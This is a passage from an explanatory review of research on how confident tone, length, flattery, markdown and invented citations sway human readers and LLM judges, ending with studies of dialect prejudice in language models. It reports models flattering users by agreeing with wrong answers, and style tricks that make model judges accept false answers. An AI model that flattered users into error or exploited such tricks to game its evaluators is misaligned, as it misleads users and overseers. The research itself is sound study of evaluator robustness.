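Moral reasoning also makes errors hard to count. Only 4% of participants reported an error in sound reasoning when the model's verdict matched the scenario's label in the dataset, compared with 27% when it contradicted the label. Some people evidently treated a conclusion they disliked as proof that the reasoning was faulty. Trivia would have been a cleaner test, because a wrong date is wrong whatever the reader thinks of it. But people also ask chatbots for advice on questions that have no verifiable answer, where they have little except the reasoning to judge.

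The finding that average trust stayed the same doesn't rule out that the confident tone led some people to trust a faulty explanation. Among participants who saw flawed reasoning, those who reported an error rated their trust in the system at 1.99, and those who didn't rated it at 3.12. The confident tone reduced reports of errors by 6.5 percentage points compared with the neutral one. If noticing an error lowers trust by the full difference between those ratings, the confident tone should have raised average trust by about 0.065 × 1.13 = 0.07 points. The uncertainty in each average was more than twice that, so such an increase might not be visible.

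Park and colleagues used words such as "definitely" to signal confidence, but the Duke group counted "definitely" as a feature of *powerless* speech. They argued that a witness who intensifies everything suggests she can't expect people to take her seriously otherwise. Both groups could be right, because one "definitely" in a short written explanation may sound sure, while 35 intensifiers in nine minutes of testimony may sound desperate. Researchers who study "confident wording" therefore have to specify which words they used and how many.

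Sometimes the intended confidence doesn't come across. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people talked for three minutes with a chatbot that asked for donations to a fictional wildlife charity. Its authoritative and submissive versions raised about the same amount. But when a separate group tried to identify the style, only 59% got it right, and fewer than a quarter recognised the submissive style when the chatbot was also optimistic. A cheerful chatbot seems to sound confident even when it is meant to sound submissive. Donations are also an imperfect measure of belief, since people may give to a charity while doubting what its chatbot says.

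### Long, friendly and flattering answers

In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. Crowdworkers reported factual errors more often in both the shortest and the longest answers, so length did not simply make answers look more accurate. Nobody had deliberately lengthened the answers, however, so the longer ones may have been better in other ways. The same paper mentions a study by Kabir and colleagues in which people preferred ChatGPT's answers to programming questions over human ones 39% of the time, although 52% of ChatGPT's answers contained errors. Kabir's group attributed this to a wordy, chatty style, an explanation that combines length with conversational tone.

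In a more controlled comparison, the Duke group recorded two versions of courtroom testimony with the same evidence. The witness gave long answers to a few questions in one and short answers to many in the other. Students without legal training thought the male witness was much more competent when he gave long answers (1.58 against −0.29), and law students thought the same of the female witness (2.40 against 0.18). The other two comparisons showed no substantial difference. Further analysis suggested that listeners assumed a lawyer who let the witness talk must think the witness was competent. This assumption can't explain why anyone would prefer a long answer from a chatbot, because no lawyer controls its length.

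Research on friendliness has mostly measured how people feel about the conversation. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had people find an embassy on a map of an imaginary city with help from a chatbot that was either warm and encouraging or brief and direct. People were more satisfied with the friendly version's communication and found the embassy more often with its help. People who had a list of written directions instead of a chatbot did best.

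Whether people found the embassy is an objective measure, which most of these studies lack. But the friendly chatbot also repeated instructions when someone seemed confused and added remarks about nearby landmarks, so the extra help may have mattered more than the warmth. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss errors, because both chatbots gave correct directions. Having both chatbots sometimes give wrong directions would test whether people are slower to notice a friendly chatbot's mistakes.

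Flattery is easier to connect with error, since one way to flatter people is to agree with them when they are wrong. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini with four personas: an objective one told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, a mildly flattering one, a strongly flattering one, and one with no instructions. A simulated user kept pressing the model to accept wrong answers. The objective persona ended up with the right answer on 82% of the questions, the one with no instructions on 60%, and the strongly flattering one on 9%.

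Separately, 200 people discussed topics such as a four-day working week with one of the personas and rated it on five-point scales. The objective persona scored 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the plain model. It was also rated the least respectful. The flattering personas did no better than the plain model on any of these ratings, perhaps because the plain model was already quite flattering.

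The people who gave the ratings never saw the questions on which the personas differed in accuracy, and there is no correct answer to whether the working week should be four days long, so the ratings don't prove that people prefer comfortable falsehoods. The raters may have disliked being contradicted, or the way the objective persona contradicted them. Naveed and Fain can't separate the two explanations, because their instructions changed both how often the persona disagreed and its tone. A useful comparison would add a persona that disagrees just as often, but warmly.

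Approval also did not reflect what people got out of the conversation. In a second study, 198 people wrote emails and revised them with feedback from one of the personas, and the final emails were about equally good regardless of persona. In the discussions, people lost confidence in their own opinion more often with the objective persona (14% of discussions) than with the plain model (4%). Whether this is good depends on whether their confidence was justified, which no one can check for opinions like these.

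A study by Bo and colleagues, summarised by Naveed and Fain, comes closest to examining missed errors. In it, a flattering assistant made it harder for people to correct their own misconceptions in a technical task. When an assistant agrees with a user's mistaken claim, the user may see no reason to check anything, whereas someone checking a confident chatbot's answer at least has the chatbot's claim to doubt.

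### When a confident speaker deserves belief

Whether a listener should believe a confident speaker more depends on how that speaker's confidence varies. Suppose that a speaker sounds sure with probability *a* when she is right and *b* when she is wrong. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence, gives

odds that she is right, given that she sounds sure = odds that she is right in general × *a*/*b*.

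Confidence is evidence that a speaker is right if *a* is larger than *b*, but not if the two are equal, however sure she sounds. The table shows this for four invented speakers, each of whom is right 70% of the time.

| Speaker | Sounds sure when right | Sounds sure when wrong | Chance of being right when sure | Chance of being right when unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A frank friend | 80% | 40% | 82% | 44% |
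| A persona that is always assertive | 100% | 100% | 70% | never unsure |
| A persona that is nearly always assertive | 98% | 95% | 71% | 48% |
| A witness who is nervous in court | 20% | 20% | 70% | 70% |

People learn what confidence means from speakers like the friend. If they apply the same rule to the assertive persona, they will give its claims an 82% chance of being true when the real figure is 70%. If they apply it to the nervous witness, they will usually give her claims a 44% chance when the real figure is again 70%. In both cases, they treat an unrelated habit of speech as evidence about the answer. Conley and colleagues worried about this for poor and uneducated witnesses, whose hesitations may reflect their status in the courtroom more than doubt about what they saw.

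*The Effects of Powerful and Powerless Speech Styles and Speaker Expertise* reports that a speaker's expertise changed how hedges affected impressions of authority. This makes sense, because "probably" can mean something different coming from an expert than from a novice.

The nearly always assertive persona shows that an instruction can weaken the link between confidence and accuracy without destroying it. The user can learn almost nothing from its confidence, but when it does hedge, which is rare, the chance that it is right drops from 71% to 48%, so someone used to its manner should take those hedges seriously. A persona could also keep the link intact. A cheerful Yorkshire farmer who says "I'm not sure about this one" only when the model is likely to be wrong would be as informative as the frank friend.

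The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment didn't know that a hidden instruction had set the tone, and nothing suggests that Park and colleagues' participants knew either, so they weren't foolish to treat the tone as a clue. But the tone should have stopped mattering once they had checked a claim for themselves, so the harm probably came from using confidence to decide which claims to check. People can reasonably save effort this way with a frank friend, but not with a chatbot whose maker has told it to sound sure.

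Users can't tell from a single answer whether a persona sounds surer when it is more likely to be right. Testers can find out by asking it a few hundred questions with known answers, counting how often it sounds sure, and comparing its error rates when it sounds sure and unsure. If the two rates are about the same, its tone doesn't indicate which answers are more likely to be right. Publishing both rates for a chatbot would help users interpret its "definitely" and "perhaps" better than an overall accuracy score does.

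## How wording and formatting sway model judges

Language models now do much of the checking that paid crowdworkers once did. These model judges learned from human-written text, and often from human ratings, so they could easily have picked up people's tendency to favor a confident tone. They may also have biases that people don't.

### Scores, choices and reference answers

A model judge scoring a single answer gives a number, say from 1 to 10, or a verdict of correct or incorrect. When comparing two answers, it picks the better one, and some developers also let it declare a tie. Many judges also write a short explanation. Reward models return only a single number. A newer kind of judge, the typed decision model, returns a probability for each option on a fixed list, such as "A is better" and "B is better".

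The developer may also supply a reference answer already known to be correct, so that the judge only has to check whether the response matches it. Without a reference, the judge has to recall the answer or work it out. When it can't do either, style is one of the few things it can still base its verdict on.

The effect of style also depends on the judge's instructions. *VerifyBench* (2025) includes a prompt for judging only whether a solution to a maths problem is correct. A rubric that Soumik tested covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. A judge that follows this rubric *should* prefer a well-organised answer to a jumbled one with the same facts. Many of the "style biases" in the literature are preferences of this kind. They matter a great deal to someone ranking two chatbots, but they don't show that style makes a judge accept a false claim, which would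 require a test with false answers.

### The same answer with and without markdown

Soumik had a model produce two versions of the answer to each of 50 questions, with the same content in both. One version was in plain prose and the other in markdown, the markup that chatbots use for headings, bullet points and bold type. Five judges compared the versions in both orders and could call a tie, which was always the right verdict.

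Each score in the table is the share of comparisons in which the judge chose markdown minus the share in which it chose prose. A score of 0 means the judge chose both equally often, and 1 means it chose markdown every time. The last column gives the equivalent score for choosing a padded answer over a shorter one with the same facts.

| Judge | Markdown, all topics | Markdown, factual questions | Markdown, creative writing | Padded answer |
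|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.90 | +0.25 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.80 | +0.40 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | +1.00 | 0.00 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.70 | +0.10 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | +0.40 | −0.45 | −0.04 |

Four of the five judges strongly preferred markdown. Three favoured padded answers, while Claude slightly favoured shorter ones. When the shorter answer lacked information, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

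Soumik and a volunteer both judged 30 of the pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, whereas four of the judges picked markdown 73% to 97% of the time. Soumik concludes that the judges are biased and not simply rewarding readability. That is convincing for the judge at 97% but less so for the judge at 73%, because the two people made only 60 choices in total and, by a rough calculation, the gap is less than two standard errors. The people also saw proper headings and bullets, while a language model reads the hash signs and asterisks that produce them.

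The two people chose the version they would prefer to read and use. Both versions made the same claims, so no judge could pick a false answer over a true one, and the result does not yet show that Markdown affects judged truth. A judge might prefer bullet points only when two answers are otherwise equal, and still reject every wrong answer, however neatly formatted.

### When the wrong answer has the better style

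In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite pairs of answers so that the wrong answer had a persuasive style. They rewrote 500 pairs each for authority, confidence and formatting. The authority and confidence pairs came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat popular misconceptions, and the formatting pairs came from maths problems.

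In the authority test, the wrong answer cited invented research, such as a 2025 study by a Dr Smith at MIT, while the right answer cited nothing. In the confidence test, the wrong answer used phrases like "It is definitively established that", while the right answer used phrases like "It is possible that". In the formatting test, the wrong answer had typeset equations and labelled steps, while the right answer was plain text. The table shows how often three judges chose the wrong answer. The last two rows come from similar tests that Yin and colleagues took from *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge* (2025).

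| Style tested | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 21.2% | 28.8% | 49.0% |
| Confident wording | 1.0% | 7.6% | 7.2% |
| Professional formatting | 2.4% | 4.8% | 8.8% |
| Positive tone | 13.6% | 13.8% | 21.1% |
| Greater length | 6.0% | 5.0% | 23.6% |

Yin and colleagues don't report how often the judges chose the wrong answer when both answers were plain, so these figures include ordinary mistakes as well as any caused by style. Still, confident wording raised Claude's error rate by at most one percentage point, even though the right answer was hedged.

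The confidence test also helps to interpret the authority test, because the questions came from the same source. Claude got only 1% of the confidence pairs wrong, so it could presumably identify most of the correct answers, and the invented citations probably caused most of its 21% error rate in the authority test. By the same reasoning, they probably caused most of Gemma's 49%. There is no such comparison for positive tone, so the science questions in that test may have been harder.

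An invented citation, however, is more than a style because it adds the claim that a study exists and supports the answer. If the study did exist, the judge would be right to take it into account. A person could look up the study, but *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) points out that the judges in the earlier bias studies it reviews had no way to check because they could not use tools.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, did compare each judge's verdicts before and after a change of style. They took pairs of answers that people had ranked, then used a model to add a persuasive feature to the worse answer and remove it from the better one. Their main measure is the share of originally correct verdicts that became wrong. A verdict is "correct" if it agrees with human preferences, so this is a test of judged quality, though some of the worse answers were also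 false. The table shows five of the 18 judges, and its last two columns pool all the cues that apply to each judge. Twelve cues apply to each of the first four judges but only nine to the reward model, which scores each answer separately and so can't be swayed by, for example, the order of the answers.

| Judge | Confident wording | Formatting | Length | All applicable cues | Net fall in accuracy (points) |
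|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 41.1% | 66.0% | 35.2% | 21.5 |
| Prometheus 7B (trained as a judge) | 68.4% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 42.4% | 20.0 |
| o4-mini | 10.3% | 13.7% | 30.5% | 12.3% | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 22.1% | 11.2% | 10.2% | 2.1 |
| Skywork V2 Llama 8B (reward model) | 6.3% | 20.4% | 15.5% | 11.4% | 1.5 |

The final column, calculated from counts in the paper, shows a much smaller effect on the better judges. Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 384 verdicts from right to wrong, but it also changed 291 from wrong to right. Many of its reversals therefore look like general instability rather than a pull towards the persuasive answer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the counts were 1,087 and 118, which is a clear pull.

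Zhou and colleagues may have understated the problem, because they dropped rewritten pairs if Gemini 2.5 Pro no longer agreed with the human ranking. This removed pairs in which the rewrite had changed which answer was better, but it would also have removed pairs in which the style had swayed Gemini.

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) separates bias from instability by sending each original prompt to the judge twice. If a judge gives the same verdict on 96% of repeated prompts but on only 85% of prompts with an added cue, the cue accounts for the 11-point difference.

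In *BIASSCOPE*, Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called JudgeBench-Pro from pairs of answers with one objectively correct answer, rewriting the wrong answer to appeal to known biases. Error rates ranged from 20.4% for the model Doubao-Seed-1.6 to 74.7% for GPT-4o, where guessing would give 50%. Lai and colleagues generated 6,200 pairs, kept only those that the model Qwen3-32B got wrong whichever answer came first, then removed more by hand, which left 1,178. Because of this selection, the benchmark is useful for comparing judges but is weak evidence of how often style misleads a judge in ordinary use.

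An earlier part of the same study, done without this selection, is more informative on that point. There, rewriting the wrong answers raised the average error rate of seven small judges by 6.9 points. Much of this kind of effect may come from length. On another benchmark, rewriting raised a Llama judge's error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, but the rate fell to 27.9% when Lai and colleagues cut the rewritten answers back to about their original length. The natural reading is that length caused most of the increase, though cutting an answer short can also damage it in ways that make it easier to reject. Lai and colleagues instead take the remaining 3 points as evidence that length is not the main cause.

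### Hedged answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether judges penalise correct answers for sounding unsure. Its main part has 2,000 answers to trivia questions, each with a reference answer. GPT-4o added phrases such as "I am confident that" or "I'm not sure, but" to the answers, and people checked the results. The table shows how often each judge accepted the answers that originally came from GPT-4.

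| Judge | Correct answers accepted: plain | Correct: hedged | Wrong answers accepted: plain | Wrong: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% | 53.2% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% | 32.1% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% | 14.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% | 8.3% | 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% | 17.9% | 11.4% |

Hedges made most of the judges stricter with both right and wrong answers. GPT-4o's signal detection criterion moved from −0.27 (leaning towards "correct") to +0.29 (leaning towards "incorrect"). Its discernment, *d′*, also fell from about 2.4 to 1.8, although the second figure is rough because there were only 156 wrong answers.

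Nine people marked samples of the same material and were right 87.3% of the time on plain answers and 87.0% on hedged ones. They had the reference answer and didn't need to treat tone as a clue, so this result is consistent with the finding that confident wording hides errors from human readers. The model judges also had the reference answer, which makes their response to hedging harder to justify. It is partly justified because some of the hedges were extreme, and an answer that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer" could be mistaken for a refusal.

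Confident phrases also lowered GPT-4o's acceptance of correct answers, but only slightly, to 91.2%. When judges had to choose between a right and a wrong answer, they chose the wrong one less often if it included a confident phrase. Together with Yin and colleagues' results, this suggests that sounding sure gives a wrong answer little advantage with a good model judge, at least when the judge can answer the question itself or is given the answer. Sounding unsure could still make a judge much less likely to accept a right answer, as it did with GPT-4o in 2024.

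The penalty can also reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B judged overall quality, a stronger GPT model beat a weaker one 58.6% of the time. After the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers, it won only 22.8% of the time. A developer who relied on this judge would have had a reason to train the stronger model not to express honest uncertainty.

### Single scores and the judge's internal states

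Cues that change which of two answers a judge prefers may have little effect on the score it gives a single answer. In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) had seven model judges score answers to 4,500 questions from 1 to 10, with and without surface changes. Changes that made an answer look better raised its score by only 0.02 to 0.24 points on average. Changes that made it look worse, such as a note that most reviewers found it unhelpful, lowered its score by 0.36 to 0.94 points.

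For Llama 3.1 8B, adding a plausible citation raised the average score by only 0.02 points, adding scholarly wording raised it by 0.17, and stating that someone had carefully revised the answer raised it by 0.78. The facts in each answer, right or wrong, stayed the same, so these figures measure changes in rated quality, not whether a judge would rate a false answer above a true one.

*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that six model judges mostly gave altered answers lower scores. GPT-4o gave the clean answers an average of 9.12, compared with 8.78 for wordy answers and 3.94 for answers with an incorrect or irrelevant reference. But the clean answers were the 50 that GPT-4o had scored highest, so their scores had almost no room to rise. The paper also describes keeping only altered answers that GPT-4o scored at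 least 9, which is hard to reconcile with the 3.94 average.

The three results on citations are compatible. An irrelevant reference is a visible flaw in an otherwise good answer. A plausible reference adds little when the judge is scoring an answer on its own. But when the judge must choose between two conflicting claims and only one has apparent evidence, that evidence can determine which claim it chooses.

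Xu and colleagues also looked inside three of their judges. As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns the text into a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and passes it on to the next layer. The researchers recorded the hidden states for plain and altered versions of the same answer and calculated the typical difference between them. This difference is a direction, *v*, in the space of possible hidden states. They then added some amount α of it while the judge was reading:

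*h*_new = *h* + α*v*.

Adding the direction to the hidden state for a plain answer made the judge score the answer as if it contained the cue. Subtracting it from the hidden state for an altered answer brought the score nearly back to normal. Random directions of the same size had less than a tenth of the effect, so disturbing the model does not by itself explain the changes in score. The directions were partly specific to each cue. Substituting one cue's direction for another's had less than half the effect, though still several times that of a random direction.

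This is good evidence that the judges encode such cues internally and that the encoding can change the score. It doesn't prove that scores normally change this way, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They also derived the directions from cases where the score moved by at least two points, so the directions reflect the judges' most biased scoring.

A simple formula applied to the hidden states also predicted which answers would lose at least a point, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.82 on three unseen sets of questions. A language model given only the text reached 0.63. A developer could use these predictions to send doubtful cases to a person, but only if the judge's hidden states are accessible, which rules out most commercial models.

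### Why style affects the verdict

One likely cause is that judges learn the preferences of whoever rated their training data. A reward model learns to predict which answers raters chose. If the raters preferred confident or well-formatted answers, a model that predicts their choices accurately will give such answers higher scores.

Lai and colleagues trained two small models on UltraFeedback, a standard set of preference data, and tested them as judges. Training raised Mistral 7B's error rate from 14.3% to 20.6% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 21.5% to 23.2%. When the researchers first rewrote the rejected answers to make them more persuasive, the error rates after training were 13.3% and 20.3%. UltraFeedback's preferences came from GPT-4, not people, so a model can evidently acquire a bias toward persuasive answers from another model.

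Better training data seems to make model judges less easily swayed by wording and formatting. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of the Skywork reward model, both built on Llama 3.1 8B. The newer version had more and better-filtered training data. Confident wording reversed 6.3% of its correct verdicts, compared with 21.6% for the older version, and formatting reversed 20.4%, compared with 46.8%.

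Style may also be a real sign of quality in the text that models learn from. People who lay out a proof in numbered steps have probably taken care over the proof itself. A judge that has learned this link will do well on ordinary answers but badly in an experiment that assigns the layout at random. Soumik's results support this explanation, because judges preferred markdown most for maths and factual questions, where structure is most useful, and least for creative writing.

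Familiarity is a third possibility. A language model assigns a probability to any text, and as a judge it might favour more probable text, which would be a machine's version of processing fluency. Chatbots write a lot of markdown, so it should be familiar to them. A sentence from EMBER such as "5 seconds is very confidently the same as 5,000 milliseconds" is odd English, which might explain why confident phrases slightly hurt an answer.

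If familiarity were the main cause, judges should also favour answers by models of their own family, whose style is closest to theirs. Soumik found no consistent preference of this kind between answers by Gemini and Claude, but the answers differed in content, so this is weak evidence against the idea. A better test would compare phrases that sound equally confident to people but differ in how probable the judge finds them.

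### Remedies

Giving a model judge a reference answer should leave less room for style to sway it, and greatly improves its accuracy on questions with a single right answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones, so guessing scores 0.5. On 500 pairs of factual answers, a judge scored 0.645 with no help and 0.919 with a reference answer. On news summaries, a reference summary did not help (0.552 against 0.565), presumably because a good summary can differ a lot from the reference.

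References have other limits. EMBER's judges had references and still penalised hedges. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that contradicts what they learned in training. If no one has written a reference, the judge can first answer the question itself and use that answer as the reference, but according to *Do Before You Judge* (2025), this helps only when the answer is right and does harm when it is wrong. A careless prompt can also make style affect the judgement again. *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) includes a prompt for the judge to look for a match with the reference in style as well as meaning, which makes sense for judging overall quality but not truth.

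Another option is to rewrite all answers in one neutral style before the judge sees them. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes a strict version, in which a model writes two sentences that differ only in the short answer each contains, then checks that the shared wording doesn't reveal which answer is right. This should remove any effect of style on such pairs. Long or hedged answers would be much harder to rewrite without changing their claims. Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting but didn't test how much this helps.

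Regression controls leave the answers alone and adjust the results afterwards. The analyst assumes that

log-odds that A beats B = (quality of A − quality of B) + β × (style of A − style of B),

where style could be length or, in the simplest case, 1 for markdown and 0 for prose. Suppose that chatbot A always uses markdown, chatbot B never does, and A wins 65% of comparisons, which is a log-odds of 0.62. If β is 0.8, the adjusted log-odds is −0.18, and A would be expected to win only 45% if both used the same format.

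The analyst can't estimate β from these two chatbots alone because their style never varies, so the analyst needs other data, such as pairs of answers with identical content. The adjustment also assumes that style matters equally across tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4's preference for markdown ranged from none in creative writing to every comparison on factual questions. If some answers are longer because they contain more correct facts, controlling for length removes credit they deserve. Even when regression corrects a ranking of chatbots, it doesn't identify which individual verdicts were wrong.

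Changing the judge's prompt is the easiest remedy. Asking for step-by-step analysis before the verdict reduced Soumik's markdown score from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude Sonnet 4. Combining step-by-step analysis with a rubric and judging in both orders raised Claude's agreement with human preferences from 58% to 69.5% but also raised its markdown score to 0.73, so a judge can agree more with people without becoming less biased.

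Yin and colleagues tested two ways of telling the judge about the bias. The first was a warning in the prompt before the judge gave its verdict. In the second, the judge gave a verdict, checked that verdict for signs of the bias, and then decided again. The table shows how often the judge chose a wrong answer.

| Style of the wrong answer | Judge | No remedy | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
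| Invented citations | Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.2% | 9.4% | 15.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 28.8% | 17.2% | 17.6% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 49.0% | 25.2% | 34.4% |
| Confident wording | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 7.6% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 7.2% | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Professional formatting | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.4% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| | gpt-oss-120b | 4.8% | 5.4% | 2.8% |
| | Gemma 4 26B | 8.8% | 9.2% | 4.4% |

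Warnings cut the errors caused by fake citations by 40% or more, a better result than the Duke group got with human jurors. They didn't reduce the errors caused by formatting, where self-critique worked better. Self-critique often failed with citations. In those cases, Claude typically recognised that the citation was fake and the claim false, but still declared its verdict unbiased because the answer was relevant to the question.

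Developers rarely know in advance which bias to warn about. When Claude was told to look for "any systematic bias", its error rate with citations fell only from 21.2% to 19.2%. When the prompt defined all seven biases in the study, the rate fell to 15.6%, the same as when the prompt named the right bias.

The tests may overstate how well these remedies work, because the citations were always on the wrong answer. A judge that responded to the warning by rejecting every answer with a citation would have scored 100%, but it would be useless for marking real answers, where citations are often a good sign. Lukassen and colleagues avoid this problem by adding some cues to the better answer as well as the worse one.

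Rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone, such as cheerful or angry, cut the accuracy of a typical typed decision model from 99% to 42%. Both answers in these pairs reached the correct result, so the models were misjudging quality rather than truth, and an angry tone arguably does make a maths solution worse. Ordinary language models from 2026 were less biased overall. A fair test of a warning would put the citation, the confident phrase or the formatting on the right answer half the time and check that the judge's accuracy improves on both halves.

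## How model judges treat dialect

Unlike bullet points or hedging, dialect hints at where a writer comes from or which community they belong to. A model judge that marks down an answer in African American English may therefore reflect a prejudice about the people who speak it. Researchers have tested models for such prejudice since at least 2024, mostly by asking them about the speaker. Far fewer have tested whether dialect makes models judge true claims to be false.

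### Matched-guise probing

*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) adapted the Montreal matched-guise test to language models. It used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each with a standard English translation. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy".

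The researchers put each version into an unfinished sentence, such as: A person who says "…" tends to be. They then recorded the probability that the model gave to various next words, such as "lazy" or "intelligent". The prompt never mentioned race. With invented probabilities, the results for this pair might be:

| Next word | After the dialect version | After the standard version | Ratio | Log of ratio |
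|---|---|---|---|---|
| lazy | 0.6% | 0.4% | 1.5 | +0.41 |
| intelligent | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.6 | −0.51 |

The association score for a word *x* is the average of these logs over all *n* pairs:

*q*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ log [*p*(*x* | dialect text *i*) / *p*(*x* | standard text *i*)].

A positive score means the model associates the word more with the dialect. If a second pair gave a ratio of 1.2 for "lazy", with a log of 0.18, the score over both pairs would be about 0.29, or a typical ratio of 1.34.

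The log of a ratio is a difference between two logs, so the formula works like the subtraction in Montreal. If a model is ten times as likely to produce "loud" as "suspicious" whatever the person says, that factor of ten affects both versions and cancels. Small changes in the prompt's wording can still shift the probabilities unpredictably, so Hofmann's group averaged over several prompts.

They also ran a version with unrelated tweets in each variety. This is more realistic but lets the topic differ along with the dialect, so only the translated pairs isolate the effect of dialect on judgement. They found the two versions broadly consistent and pooled them in the main results.

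### The 2024 findings

The experiment covered twelve versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. When the prompt named Black people, GPT-4 associated them most strongly with the words "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt quoted the dialect without naming Black people, the top words were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant".

Dialect also affected hypothetical decisions about the speaker. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and judged them to have lower IQs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant, the models convicted 68.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. For defendants guilty of murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time when the tweet was in African American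 English and 22.8% when it was in standard English.

Larger models predicted African American English text better but showed stronger prejudice against its speakers, which suggests that the prejudice does not come from failing to understand the dialect. Training on human feedback did not remove it. On a favourability scale from −2 to 2, the words that models associated with Black people when they were explicitly named scored −0.22 for GPT-3, which was not trained this way, and 1.05 for GPT-3.5, which was. The words associated with the dialect scored −1.15 for GPT-3 and −1.03 for GPT-3.5, a difference that could easily be chance.

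Hofmann and colleagues describe the models' hidden stereotypes as more negative than any that researchers have recorded in people, including Americans surveyed in 1933. That comparison is weaker than the rest of the study because, as Nguyen and Rosseel point out, the people and the models responded to different material. The people chose adjectives from a list to describe a named group, while the models completed sentences about a tweet's author. Nobody knows which adjectives people in 1933 would have chosen after reading the tweets.

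### Later models, and dialects by name

These models are now old, but newer ones have shown similar prejudice. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5 Mini, on seven regional varieties such as Bavarian and Low German. GPT-4o translated 350 passages from Wikipedia articles in these varieties into standard German, and a native speaker corrected the results.

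Each prompt described two writers, one using a dialect and the other the standard language. In half of the experiment, the model saw a passage by each writer, and in the other half it saw only a label such as "Writes in Alemannic German dialect". The model then had to assign each of ten adjectives to one of the writers. For education, the bias score is the share of the dialect writer's adjectives that mean "uneducated", plus the share of the standard writer's adjectives that mean "educated", minus 1. If each writer gets four adjectives that fit the stereotype and one that contradicts it, the score is 4/5 + 4/5 − 1 = 0.6.

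All ten models showed significant bias with both the passages and the labels. They associated dialect writers with unfriendliness, although Germans tend to regard dialect speakers as friendly. The models also made stereotyped recommendations, such as sending the dialect writer to a recruitment stall for farmworkers and the other writer to one for psychiatrists. Not every association is a prejudice, since dialect speakers are more common in rural areas. The adjective task forces a choice, so a model with a slight but consistent preference would get the maximum bias score.

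Naming the dialect produced more bias than using it, whereas in the 2024 study naming race produced much less bias than using dialect. This may be because developers train models not to insult racial groups but have paid less attention to Bavarian speakers. A label also identifies the dialect, which a model would otherwise have to recognise from a passage.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, found that labels also increase bias against African American English. They gave three models 2,019 pairs of tweets and asked for ratings from 1 to 5 on twelve traits, including intelligence, rudeness and incoherence. The models rated the dialect tweets worse when given each tweet alone, and the gap grew when they were given both versions together. Training Llama 3.1 8B to give both versions the same score narrowed some of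 the gaps for single tweets but did not reliably narrow them for tweets shown side by side.

This matters because many model judges work by comparing two answers. But a wider gap in a comparison does not necessarily mean a stronger prejudice. A model that rates tweets one at a time on a five-point scale may give both versions a 3 even if it slightly prefers one. When it compares two tweets that say the same thing, dialect is almost the only difference left to rate.

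In a study of voice assistants, *The Voice Behind the Words*, direct comparisons revealed a difference that single ratings missed. Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to three speech models in six accents, and a model judge assessed the written replies without knowing the accents. Its ratings of single replies showed no significant effect of accent. In direct comparisons, replies to Eastern European voices lost 192 times and won 142 times, and human raters also found those replies less helpful. Prejudice against an accent cannot explain the judge's choices, because it never heard the voices, so the comparisons had presumably picked up a real difference in the replies.

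### Reward models

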